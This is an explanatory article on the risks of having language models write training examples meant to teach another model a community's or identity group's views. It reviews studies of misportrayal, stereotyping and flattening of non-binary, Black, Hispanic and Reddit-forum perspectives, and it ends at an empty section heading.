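# Risks of using language models to write the examples that teach them a group's perspective

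## What does it mean for a model to write examples of a group's views?

Developers sometimes want a language model to answer questions the way members of a particular community would. One way to teach it is with examples, or demonstrations, that each pair a question with the answer a member would supposedly give. Members could write these pairs themselves, but that takes time and money, so developers often have a second language model, the generator, write them. The model that learns from these examples is the student model.

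Problems arise because the model writing the examples isn't a member of the community. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked non-binary people, and four language models told to speak as a non-binary person, "What is it like to be a non-binary person in American society today?" The models often described the same hardship, that other people ignore their pronouns. One human participant wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. Another, who identified as transmasculine and used both he/him and they/them pronouns, called the matter "a bit complicated".

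The models' answer isn't false, and plenty of non-binary people would presumably agree with it. But if a developer stored it as the correct answer a hundred times, the student would learn that this is what non-binary people say, and it would learn nothing from either of the two people above. Wang and colleagues compared answers but didn't train a student on them, and the same is true of most of the research relevant to this problem.

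### How a model learns from an example

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as running the model on examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge amount of text from across the internet.

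Pre-training teaches a model a great deal but leaves it poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, includes an example from Llama 3.1 405B after pre-training alone. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

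That further training is fine-tuning, and its simplest form uses demonstrations. For a question *x* and a demonstrated answer *y*, the developer adjusts the student's weights θ to shrink a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the demonstrations:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the demonstrated answer. The loss is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. The formula has no term for the community, so the loss falls as the student moves towards the demonstrated answer, whoever wrote it and whether or not any member of the community would accept it. The student also learns how often each answer appears. If seven demonstrations of a question give one answer and three give another, a student that fits them perfectly will split its own answers seven to three. If the generator writes the first answer all ten times,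 a student that fits them perfectly will always give that answer.

In in-context learning, the developer puts examples in the prompt and the model picks up their pattern without any change to its weights. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, tried both in-context learning and fine-tuning when they built models of eight Reddit forums. For in-context learning, they put the 300 most relevant forum comments into the prompt for every question. These were raw comments, so they are only loosely "examples" in the sense used here. For fine-tuning, they had GPT-4o write between 234 and 1,032 demonstrations per forum from the forum's posts, then trained a student model for each forum on about 85% of them. Fine-tuning the smaller of their two student models took about three minutes.

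One of those demonstrations asks how the government should tax legalized marijuana. For the forum r/Liberal, GPT-4o answered that taxes should fund public services and health initiatives. For r/Anarcho_Capitalism, it answered that taxes should be minimal or zero to prevent black markets. Each forum's view is given in one sentence, though the r/Liberal data alone held 31,233 comments across all topics.

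Persona prompting takes less work and uses no examples. The developer describes a person or group and tells the model to speak as them; Wang and colleagues used the words "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." Even an instruction this short involves choices. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of such prompts, treats how a prompt conveys the group and how it assigns the role as separate decisions. Persona prompting is an alternative to demonstrations for steering a model, but it can also produce them, since a developer can give the persona to the generator and save the answers. A study of persona answers is therefore relevant here even if nobody trained a model on them, because it examines the kind of text that would go into the training set. What a student model would learn from that text is a separate question.

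Demonstrations from a generator are a kind of synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real data. Training a student model on a stronger model's outputs is an established technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers producing highly capable models with as few as 1,000 generated examples. In ordinary distillation the student should resemble the stronger model, but a student learning a community's perspective should resemble the community's members, and the generator only stands in for them. If the student's output is later used to train another model, errors may also compound, in the extreme case causing the loss of rare content and variety that researchers call model collapse.

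### Three goals, and how a bad example spoils each

Teaching a model to speak for particular groups is part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to build models that represent many people's values and views instead of one average. Standard training aims roughly at that average. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train the model to give the kind they prefer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this treats meaningful differences between people as noise. They propose three separate things a pluralistic model might do.

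An Overton pluralistic model answers a contested question with the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If the model that writes the training examples reproduces only a community's best-known position, the student model trained on them will leave out the minority position, and if it makes up a position, the student will present a view nobody holds. Even with perfect examples, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that a badly drawn window can produce false balance.

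A steerable model takes a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects the attribute. The student learns what the attribute means from the demonstrations. If every example labeled "non-binary person" brings up pronouns, the student will associate the label with pronouns, and a user who asks for that perspective by name will get the generator's version of it. Steerable models seem the most exposed to this problem because their answers depend so heavily on the label. Sorensen and colleagues warn that attributes drawn too broadly risk stereotyping people. They add that people within a population may still disagree after the model has conditioned on that population, in which case there is no single faithful answer to demonstrate.

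A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opinion held by 70% of people, which the model should produce 70% of the time. Errors in these proportions appear only across a set of training examples. Suppose 70% of a group's members favour a policy and 30% oppose it, but the generator writes 95 answers in favour and 5 against. A member could read all 100 and find nothing that a real member wouldn't say, yet a model trained to match them would overstate support by 25 percentage points. Correcting the mix requires knowing the true proportions, and for many open-ended questions it isn't clear that anyone has measured them.

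### Why developers generate the examples anyway

People use models to write these examples mostly because it is cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of preference examples, each of which contains two answers and a judgment of which is better. A human-made example cost about $1.30, while a model-made one cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarization. The human figure is rough, because they divided what an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers by the number of examples it collected, but it puts the ratio for helpfulness near 130 to 1. When they spent equal sums on each kind, at budgets from $100 to $1,000, models trained on the synthetic data did at least as well as those trained on the human data, as judged by another model on helpfulness and summary quality. They did not examine whether the data represented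 a community, so the price gap probably carries over to demonstrations of a group's views, but the finding about quality may not.

Generating group examples can cost even less. He and colleagues paid about $2 to generate their whole politics collection and $5 for the one on diet, or roughly a tenth of a cent per item. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to expand 762 short debate claims into 3,810 longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments, partly because human annotation makes existing collections of viewpoints expensive to enlarge.

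Another reason is that surveys are slow and some groups are hard to reach at any price. When He and colleagues tried to survey the Reddit forums directly, moderators immediately removed the posts, and some forums banned the researchers' accounts. The researchers took this as a sign of how difficult it is to survey online communities. Moderators delete posts for many reasons, but it's possible that the community, or whoever runs it, did not want to take part. If so, the researchers used a generator to answer on its behalf anyway. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should respect a group's right to opt out of such representation, and they point to indigenous communities that do not want AI developers collecting their data and opinions.

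Ziems and colleagues also list scarce, sensitive or expensive data among the ordinary reasons to use synthetic text. Scarcity is a weaker reason than it seems for small communities, because if members have left little writing for a developer to collect, they have probably also left little to train the generator on. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of the 37% of the world's population who have never used the internet.

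The most sympathetic reason for using a model instead of people is that some of the work is unpleasant. A developer who wants a group's judgments of abusive messages has to show people abusive messages. Wang and colleagues are otherwise critical of replacing people with models, but they accept that sparing participants distressing content can be a reason to do it.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but reinforces bias, which leans the same way every time. For teaching a model a community's views, synthetic data is a worse tradeoff than this rule suggests, because some of the apparent noise in human answers is disagreement among members, which the model was supposed to learn.

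### What counts as a group

The research covers at least three kinds of group, and a result about one needn't hold for another.

People in a demographic category share an attribute, but they may never have met and may agree on very little. Wang and colleagues used 16 such categories, based on race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred people's values from their past judgments and grouped them by those values. These groups predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. So it may be a mistake to ask even a good generator for "a Baby Boomer's view of immigration".

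An online community is made up of people who chose to join it. It has a topic, often a shared outlook, and an archive that a developer can feed to a generator. He et al., for example, had about 600,000 comments from r/keto, a forum on low-carbohydrate dieting. Members who post the most are overrepresented in the archive, and He et al. acknowledge that their method may leave out members who are in the minority.

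A culture is harder to define. It includes language, custom and shared norms, and it contains every demographic category and many communities. Researchers often use a country or a language as a proxy for it. Ziems and colleagues note that text translated from English can lack the context that writing from the place itself would have. A generator that works mainly from English sources could plausibly produce text with the same weakness.

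Examples written for any of these groups can go wrong in several ways. Misportrayal means that the answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what members say themselves. A caricature exaggerates the traits that distinguish the group, and a reader can tell it apart from the model's default answer. Flattening means that the answers attributed to a group vary less than its real members do. These faults often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, a hundred answers can vary and still all be an outsider's guesses, and copying one accurate answer a hundred times flattens the group without misportraying anyone.

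## How are the examples made, and where do the generator's assumptions enter?

When a generator writes an answer for a community, the content comes partly from the developer's prompt and partly from what the model picked up about that community in pre-training. The less the developer supplies, the more the answer depends on the model's assumptions about the group. Researchers call it grounding when the prompt includes material from real members, such as posts or survey answers. Some pipelines use almost none, while others use thousands of members' comments.

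### Starting from a description of a person

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONA*, wanted test data for pluralistic alignment that didn't depend on recruiting people. They began with individual records from a US Census Bureau survey, so each persona's core demographics are those of a real person. They added a personality profile based on published statistics on the "Big Five" traits, and some values and quirks from a list they had compiled by hand. GPT-4 removed the roughly 8.5% of profiles that contradicted themselves, then filled in open-ended parts such as lifestyle. The result was 1,586 personas. Whether such model-written detail makes a persona more accurate is a separate question.

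The questions came from prompts that real people had written for an earlier project, PRISM. GPT-4 discarded questions unlikely to divide opinion, which together with some simpler filters cut 8,011 prompts to 3,868. GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing any persona. It then received the persona and rewrote its answer to reflect that person's values. The two answers became a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as the one the persona prefers. There are 200 pairs per persona, or 317,200 in total.

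Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewrite to GPT-4's default answer. When they had a model play the persona and choose, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time, but this mostly shows agreement between models about the persona. The assumption also excludes anyone who fits the description but is happy with the default answer, because every preferred answer in the data departs from it.

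The human check has a similar weakness. Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people, showed each of them one of 20 personas, and asked them to choose answers as that persona would. GPT-4's agreement with them mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So people and GPT-4 have similar ideas about what a person of a given description would like, but a stereotype they share would also raise the score. Castricato and colleagues didn't ask people who fit the descriptions, and they accept that their data may not match real preferences and could perpetuate stereotypes.

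One sensible precaution was to match personas with questions at random. Otherwise a student might have learned to connect a topic with whichever demographic group raises it most often.

### Starting from survey answers

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 only to reword 50 questions from the World Values Survey, a poll that covers many countries, and kept the answers people had given. They chose this design because they expected a model that wrote cultural data directly to reproduce its own cultural bias.

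GPT-4 wrote several versions of each question, and a filter dropped any that scored too low on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to the original. GPT-4 then swapped in synonyms, and the filter ran again. This produced ten variants per question, or 500 new examples for each of nine cultures. Every variant kept the original question's answer. Performance improved up to 500 generated examples and fell at 1,000, which is plausible if rewording a question adds no new information about the culture.

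Fifty people rated how closely the new questions matched the originals and gave them 4.60 out of 5 on average, but the filter accepted at least one strange variant. The survey asks whether people agree that "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud." In the variant, the speaker brings "vanity" to their parents, and the data records respondents who agreed with the original as agreeing with this version too.

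A bigger distortion happens before GPT-4 is used, because Li and colleagues gave each culture a single answer per question. They defined cultures by language, and where several countries share a language, they averaged the answers from a few of them, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic. Their Arabic answer to whether men make better political leaders than women is "strongly agree", and their English answer is "disagree". If half the respondents to a question strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, the average would be a middling answer that none of them gave. Using real survey data protects against invented opinions, but it doesn't preserve disagreement within a culture if the developer averages the answers first.

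The fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, mainly on tasks such as spotting offensive language. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the Arabic model answers new questions as Jordanians would.

### Starting from a community's own posts

Community-Cross-Instruct, the method He and colleagues used to build models of five political and three diet forums on Reddit, gives the generator the most to work with. It has five steps:

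1. **Sort the posts by topic.** Software groups texts with similar content, and texts that fit no group drop out. He and colleagues kept a topic only if all the forums in the domain, or all but one, discussed it. That left 41 topics in politics and 148 in diet.
2. **Draw samples.** For each topic, they took random batches of 50 texts from each forum, with at most five batches per forum.
3. **Have GPT-4o write questions and answers.** Each prompt contains one batch from every forum that has the topic, under the forum's name, so a politics prompt can hold 250 comments. GPT-4o writes three open-ended questions with one answer per forum, and two multiple-choice questions with the option each forum would pick. Open-ended answers must be shorter than 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words.
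4. **Fine-tune the students.** The open-ended questions and answers from 85% of the prompts become demonstrations.
5. **Test them.** Each student answers the multiple-choice questions from the other 15% of prompts. An answer is correct if it matches GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's answer for r/NeutralPolitics on how to tax legalized marijuana was about "balanced taxes", while its answers for r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald were both about avoiding high taxes. On a multiple-choice question about the key concern over marijuana use among young people, GPT-4o chose mental health for r/Liberal, r/NeutralPolitics and r/Anarcho_Capitalism, harder drugs for r/Conservative, and addiction for r/AskThe_Donald. A student model that chose addiction for r/Conservative would be marked wrong, although some conservatives on Reddit almost certainly worry about addiction.

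He and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two methods that require no training: putting 300 relevant comments in the prompt, and just naming the forum there. The table shows the average percentage of answers that matched GPT-4o's. Random guessing would match about 25%.

| Domain and student | 300 comments in prompt | Forum named in prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and forum named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
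| Politics, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 63.0 |
| Politics, GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Diet, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 67.8 |
| Diet, GPT-3.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

In the politics tests, Llama often responded to the long prompt of 300 comments with irrelevant text, so the enormous gains over that baseline mostly reflect Llama's failure to answer the prompt. Naming the forum is a much stronger baseline. Compared with it, fine-tuning alone scored 1.3 to 7.6 points higher in three cases and 1.4 points lower in the fourth. Results were also mixed on topics absent from the training data.

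It's a little odd that a forum's name alone does so well. Llama and GPT-3.5 may already have accurate information about these forums, or GPT-4o's answer key may reflect a popular image of each forum that the student models also associate with the name. The scores can't distinguish these explanations because GPT-4o wrote both the demonstrations and the test answers, which He and colleagues acknowledge may inflate their results. Some of the questions also have little to do with any community. One is about a realistic rate of weekly weight loss, which a model could answer from general knowledge.

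### Which posts reach the generator

Distortion can first enter when the developer decides what counts as the community, before the generator has read anything. *RedditPersona* (2026), a toolkit for building community models from Reddit data, treats it as an open question whether the right unit is a forum, a network of people who interact, or a cluster of people who write about similar things. He et al. used forums, so anyone who comments on r/Conservative counts as part of that community, including visitors who came to argue.

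GPT-4o was also given very little of the collected text. r/Conservative has 303 demonstrations at three per prompt, which means 101 batches, or 5,050 texts out of about 2.4 million. Because the texts were sampled randomly, this is less of a problem than it sounds, at least for common opinions. My main worry about the topic rule is that it excludes any subject that only one forum cares about, however central the subject is to that forum.

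Sampling single comments loses context too. He and colleagues treated every comment as independent of its thread. A reply like "sure, that'll work" could be sincere or sarcastic, and GPT-4o has to guess which without the comment above it.

The prompt template used by He and colleagues also has no place for votes, so a comment that members liked looks the same to the model as one they disliked. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell the difference unaided. It took comments from 15 Reddit forums, half from the top 5% by score and half from the bottom 70%, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini which were which. With a basic prompt, the models missed over 80% of the comments that members had valued, especially those with inside references, casual humor or personal experience. The best prompted result was 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is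 perfect, while a small model trained on the forums' own votes scored 0.74. Newer models may do better, but He and colleagues used GPT-4o as their generator, and it seems poorly equipped to judge which of 50 comments represent the forum.

A developer can avoid some of this by using answers that people wrote. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, used members' tweets word for word as the answers. But to remove low-quality text, they kept at most 10,000 tweets per community, choosing those with the lowest perplexity, meaning the ones a language model could predict most easily. This filter could plausibly also remove people with unusual things to say.

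### Asking for questions that divide the communities

He et al. told GPT-4o to write questions that "trigger different responses that differentiate between different subreddits". This is reasonable, because a question that every forum answers identically teaches a student model nothing specific to its own forum. But the demonstrations then focus on disagreements, so even if every answer were accurate, the collection would leave out most of what the forums have in common.

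The answers themselves may also shift. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), a study of political stereotypes in language models, defines how representative an attribute *a* is of a group *X*⁺ by comparison with a contrasting group *X*⁻:

$$R(a) = \frac{P(a \mid X^+)}{P(a \mid X^-)}$$

Suppose 10% of one forum's members and 1% of another's want to abolish all taxes, while 80% of the first and 60% of the second want lower taxes. Members of the first forum are then 10 times as likely as members of the second to want abolition, but only about 1.3 times as likely to want lower taxes. A generator built to give the answer that best separates the forums would choose abolition, which 90% of the first forum's members don't support. On this account, stereotypes are strongest when people give too much weight to attributes that are distinctive but rare.

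This may have happened in Community-Cross-Instruct, but it hasn't been shown. He and colleagues found almost no agreement beyond chance between r/Liberal and r/Conservative on the multiple-choice questions (a kappa of 0.01), which they read as a sign of deep polarization. But GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answers, and it was instructed to write questions that bring out differences. The diet forums reached 0.38 to 0.41 under the same method, so the instruction doesn't always produce total disagreement. Running the pipeline without it would show how much it contributes to the disagreement, but He and colleagues don't report doing so.

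### Turning fifty comments into one answer

Suppose that in a batch of 50 comments, 28 are for low marijuana taxes, 15 are for no tax, and 7 are against legalization altogether. GPT-4o has to give the forum's answer in about two dozen words, so it will probably write that the forum wants low taxes. The student model will then be trained on an answer that leaves out the other 22 comments.

Direct evidence shows that models underrepresent minority opinions when they condense many people's views, though it comes from summaries and not demonstrations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,000 written opinions from Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI has changed their lives. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented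 each opinion, from 0 to 1. Self-described minority opinions scored lower with every summarizer, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

Those gaps are small, and the scoring model is imperfect, since its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48. But group size alone doesn't seem to explain the gaps. In a related test, software picked out unusual opinions by their content, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest, while random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The loss is probably larger in demonstrations, because an answer of two dozen words has much less room than a summary to mention a minority.

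### What the forum's name brings with it

GPT-4o receives each batch under a heading such as "Comments from r/Conservative", and its training data surely included a good deal about American conservatives. He and colleagues anticipated the problem and told it "Do NOT rely on your background knowledge about the specific subreddits". The instruction is reasonable, but GPT-4o may not follow it. An instruction makes some answers more likely but doesn't remove anything the model has learned, and the answer doesn't show where its content came from. GPT-4o also needs background knowledge to understand the comments. For example, one of the keywords for the abortion topic is "roe", which a reader who hasn't heard of Roe v. Wade wouldn't understand.

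Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested this kind of instruction on factual questions. They gave six models a passage and told them to ignore their own beliefs and answer only from the passage. All six did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictory passages than with passages that matched what it had learned. The contradiction made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage.

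Other results are more reassuring. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source about 94% to 100% of the time, even when it conflicted with their training. A generator may well report a position, then, if the prompt states one clearly. A batch of 50 comments is harder because the comments can disagree, and the generator has to infer the forum's answer from all of them. That is closer to the task where Sun and colleagues found interference than to copying. Longer prompts may make the problem worse. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when a prompt conflicts with a model's prior knowledge, the model falls back on that knowledge more often as the prompt grows. All of this evidence concerns facts, so applying it to a forum's opinions is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

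A generator's prior knowledge of a group does harm mainly when it is inaccurate. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, had two Gemini models write comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 as members of 207 Reddit forums, and compared the tone with that of real comments. The models saw no posts from the forums, so a forum's name could help only through what they already knew. Including the name improved the match in tone for 79 forums and worsened it for 85 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and improved it for 95 and worsened it for 75 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The name helped both models reproduce which forums were more positive or negative overall, but it helped much less in predicting how a forum would react to a particular article. This limits its use for writing demonstrations, since each one has to answer a particular question.

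A developer could easily test for this by replacing the names with neutral labels, or swapping them, and checking whether the answers change. If r/Liberal's comments produce conservative answers when labeled as r/Conservative's, the answers are coming from the name rather than the comments. He and colleagues report no such test, although they note that their method can handle communities without names.

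### Comparing the finished answers with people's

He and colleagues did check the end product. Seven annotators, four for politics and three for diet, searched the forums for relevant posts and answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions on each forum's behalf. GPT-4o's answers matched theirs 75% of the time for r/Liberal, 65% for r/Anarcho_Capitalism, and 55% for both r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald. For the diet forums, agreement ranged from 70% for r/keto to 50% for r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders. There was no result for r/NeutralPolitics.

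He and colleagues call this strong agreement for most of the forums. That seems generous, since 55% means GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed on 9 of the 20 political questions. With only 20 questions for politics and 10 for diet, the true figures could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The annotators were also mostly outsiders to the forums, so some of the errors may be theirs. A wrong answer could also come from an unlucky batch of comments, the push for contrast, the word limit or the forum's reputation, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

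The evidence is better for bare persona prompts, the least grounded method, because Wang and colleagues compared the answers with real members' own.

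## Do the examples sound like members of the group or like outsiders?

Web pages rarely state their author's race, gender or disability. A blind woman who posts a recipe has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model trained on the recipe can't connect it with blind people. The words "blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang and colleagues argue that a model asked to speak as a member of a group will therefore draw on what others have written about the group at least as much as on what members have written.

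When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Blindness has very little to do with how many visas a country should issue, but a sighted person trying to imagine a blind person's politics might make the same connection.

Wang and colleagues' argument concerns models that learn from ordinary web text, and they make no claim about training data that records who wrote what. Giving the generator members' own posts, as He and colleagues did, partly avoids the problem, but prompting it with only a persona doesn't.

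### Comparing the models with members and with outsiders

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues recruited 100 people who had each of 16 American identities and 100 who didn't, for a total of 3,200. Members answered as themselves, and outsiders tried to answer as a member would. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models) then wrote 100 answers to each question under each identity. All four models date from the summer of 2023, so the results are out of date as evidence about any particular model.

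There is no agreed way to measure how similar two paragraphs are, so the study used six measures. Two count shared words, and two compare meaning, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers. The other two compare scores on a five-point scale, such as how challenging an answer makes life in America sound. With four models, that gives 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

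When asked "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?", the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Each identity also got two political questions, which added 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 32 of those 48 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people.

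White people had the highest count on the first question, even though the web contains an enormous amount of writing by White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so text that mentions whiteness tends to come from other people. Text that mentions non-binary people or people with impaired vision also tends to come from others, but the reason is that others discuss these groups a lot. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

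The counts are less decisive than they look. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because the six measures all score the same answers. Members' and outsiders' answers also often didn't differ significantly, and in those cases it matters little which group a model resembles more.

Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that AI had probably written 6 of the outsiders' answers about being non-binary, compared with 2 of the members'. For women, the figures were 8 and 0. Wang and colleagues left these answers in because they found no reliable way to filter them out. Two of the six measures use only the most similar human answer, so a few chatbot answers among the outsiders' could make that group seem closer to the model than it was. The other measures should be less sensitive to this, so it probably doesn't overturn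 the result.

The effect disappeared in annotation tasks, where people and models judged whether short messages were toxic or reworded gloomy ones to sound positive. Members and outsiders differed least on these tasks, and changing the persona barely changed the models' answers. So the risk seems to depend on the task being demonstrated. An outsider's picture of a group can influence a description of the group's life much more than it can influence a toxicity rating.

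### Using a name instead of a label

People sign their writing but seldom state their race, so Wang and colleagues tried prompts such as "You are Ebony Washington" in place of "a Black woman". For Black women and Black men, the names usually brought the answers closer to members' own, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2, but the answers still didn't fully match. Names for White people helped less. The method can't help non-binary people or people with impaired vision, the two groups the models misportrayed most consistently, because a name doesn't reveal either trait.

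A newer test suggests that names improve the wording more than the opinions. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* covers five open models and signals race with a surname and gender with a title, as in "Ms. Garcia". Names reduced the number of words that set a group's self-descriptions apart from those of White or male personas. When English prompts used wording like "Think of a Hispanic woman", one model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language, but with surnames it wrote all of them in English.

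The same study compared the models' answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans from each group. For the model that came closest, the average distance was 0.14 with both names and ordinary labels, where 0 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.25. Rewriting the label as a short interview, in which the persona states their race and gender, reduced the distance to 0.12, but doing the same with names left it at 0.14. A generator given a name might therefore write demonstrations that contain fewer clichés but represent the group's views no better. Some surnames common among Black Americans also produced French personas instead, including a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris.

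### What newer models do

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day." They gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using personas that matched the participants' demographics at four levels of detail. This produced 1,512 personas to compare with 756 human answers.

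The words that most distinguished the models' text for Hispanic personas from their text for White personas included "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz". For the Hispanic participants, the distinctive words included "technical", "science", "lord" and "design". Only 21 participants were Hispanic, so a few engineers and one or two devout Christians could account for the human list. But real groups include people like that, and the models' text mostly left them out. Race remained the main theme even when the prompt also gave the persona's occupation and relationship status.

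Part of this difference may come from the setup. The researchers told the models what race to be, but told the people they surveyed only that the survey was about how individuals express their identities. People might mention race more if it were in the question. Still, a developer who writes persona prompts does what Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did, and would get the same kind of text. The study can't show whether the models sound like outsiders in particular, because no outsiders took part, though many outsiders would probably also have mentioned the abuela.

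Ratings are easier to compare than paragraphs. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 43,402 ratings by 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, rate the same texts on the same five-point scale. Each model rated a text once without a persona and again as a member of a group. This tested whether the persona brought the model's ratings closer to those of the group's real members.

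Suppose the model gives probability $p_j$ to point *j* on the scale, and a share $q_j$ of the group's raters chose that point. The match between them is:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j\right|$$

The outer sum measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's ratings into the group's. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if all the model's ratings are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other.

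Without a persona, most of the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. Adding personas widened this gap in instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use. The match improved slightly for White people and for men, but got worse for women, Asian people and especially Black people. On offensiveness, adding a Black persona to a prompt that didn't mention race lowered the match with Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one point further from their ratings. For Black women, the match fell by 0.087.

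The errors seem to reflect an outsider's assumption about who takes offense. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher for offensiveness than the average rater, but the Black persona raised the instruction-tuned models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the woman persona raised the scores by 0.039. No minority persona made the politeness ratings worse, but mostly because the models had been rating everything as too impolite and the personas happened to raise their scores.

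Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's view of one comment could rest on one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their results with a cruder measure and with equal numbers of raters per group, and the main pattern held. Their models had at most 70 billion parameters and were much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, so better generators may behave differently. Within the study, though, personas helped larger models no more than smaller ones.

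One result fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' explanation. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested models that had only been pre-trained, and the personas improved these models' match with every group. If the fault came only from who writes about whom on the web, these models should have shown it too. Instruction training seems to contribute to the fault as well.

### Asking about the group instead of speaking as it

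Models do better when they estimate a group's opinion instead of acting it out. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They got the true figures by having at least 50 members of each group judge each of 120 comments. One estimate from a model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments.

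A model can match the accuracy of a small sample of group members and still be far off, because small samples are noisy. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. If a developer asks one woman and treats her yes or no as the group's view, the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Averaging four women's answers reduces this to 0.06. A model that always guessed 36% would do about as well, because it would be off by 24 percentage points, and 0.24 squared is about 0.06.

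This is still useful to a developer who can reach only a few members. But people did better than most models at judging which comments men and non-binary people would see differently, and the models' errors grew as groups became rarer or more specific. Amin and colleagues also warn against assuming that the result holds for politics or cultural values. An estimate that 60% of a group holds a view could help a developer decide how many demonstrations should express it, but someone would still have to write those demonstrations.

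### Speaking for people who could speak for themselves

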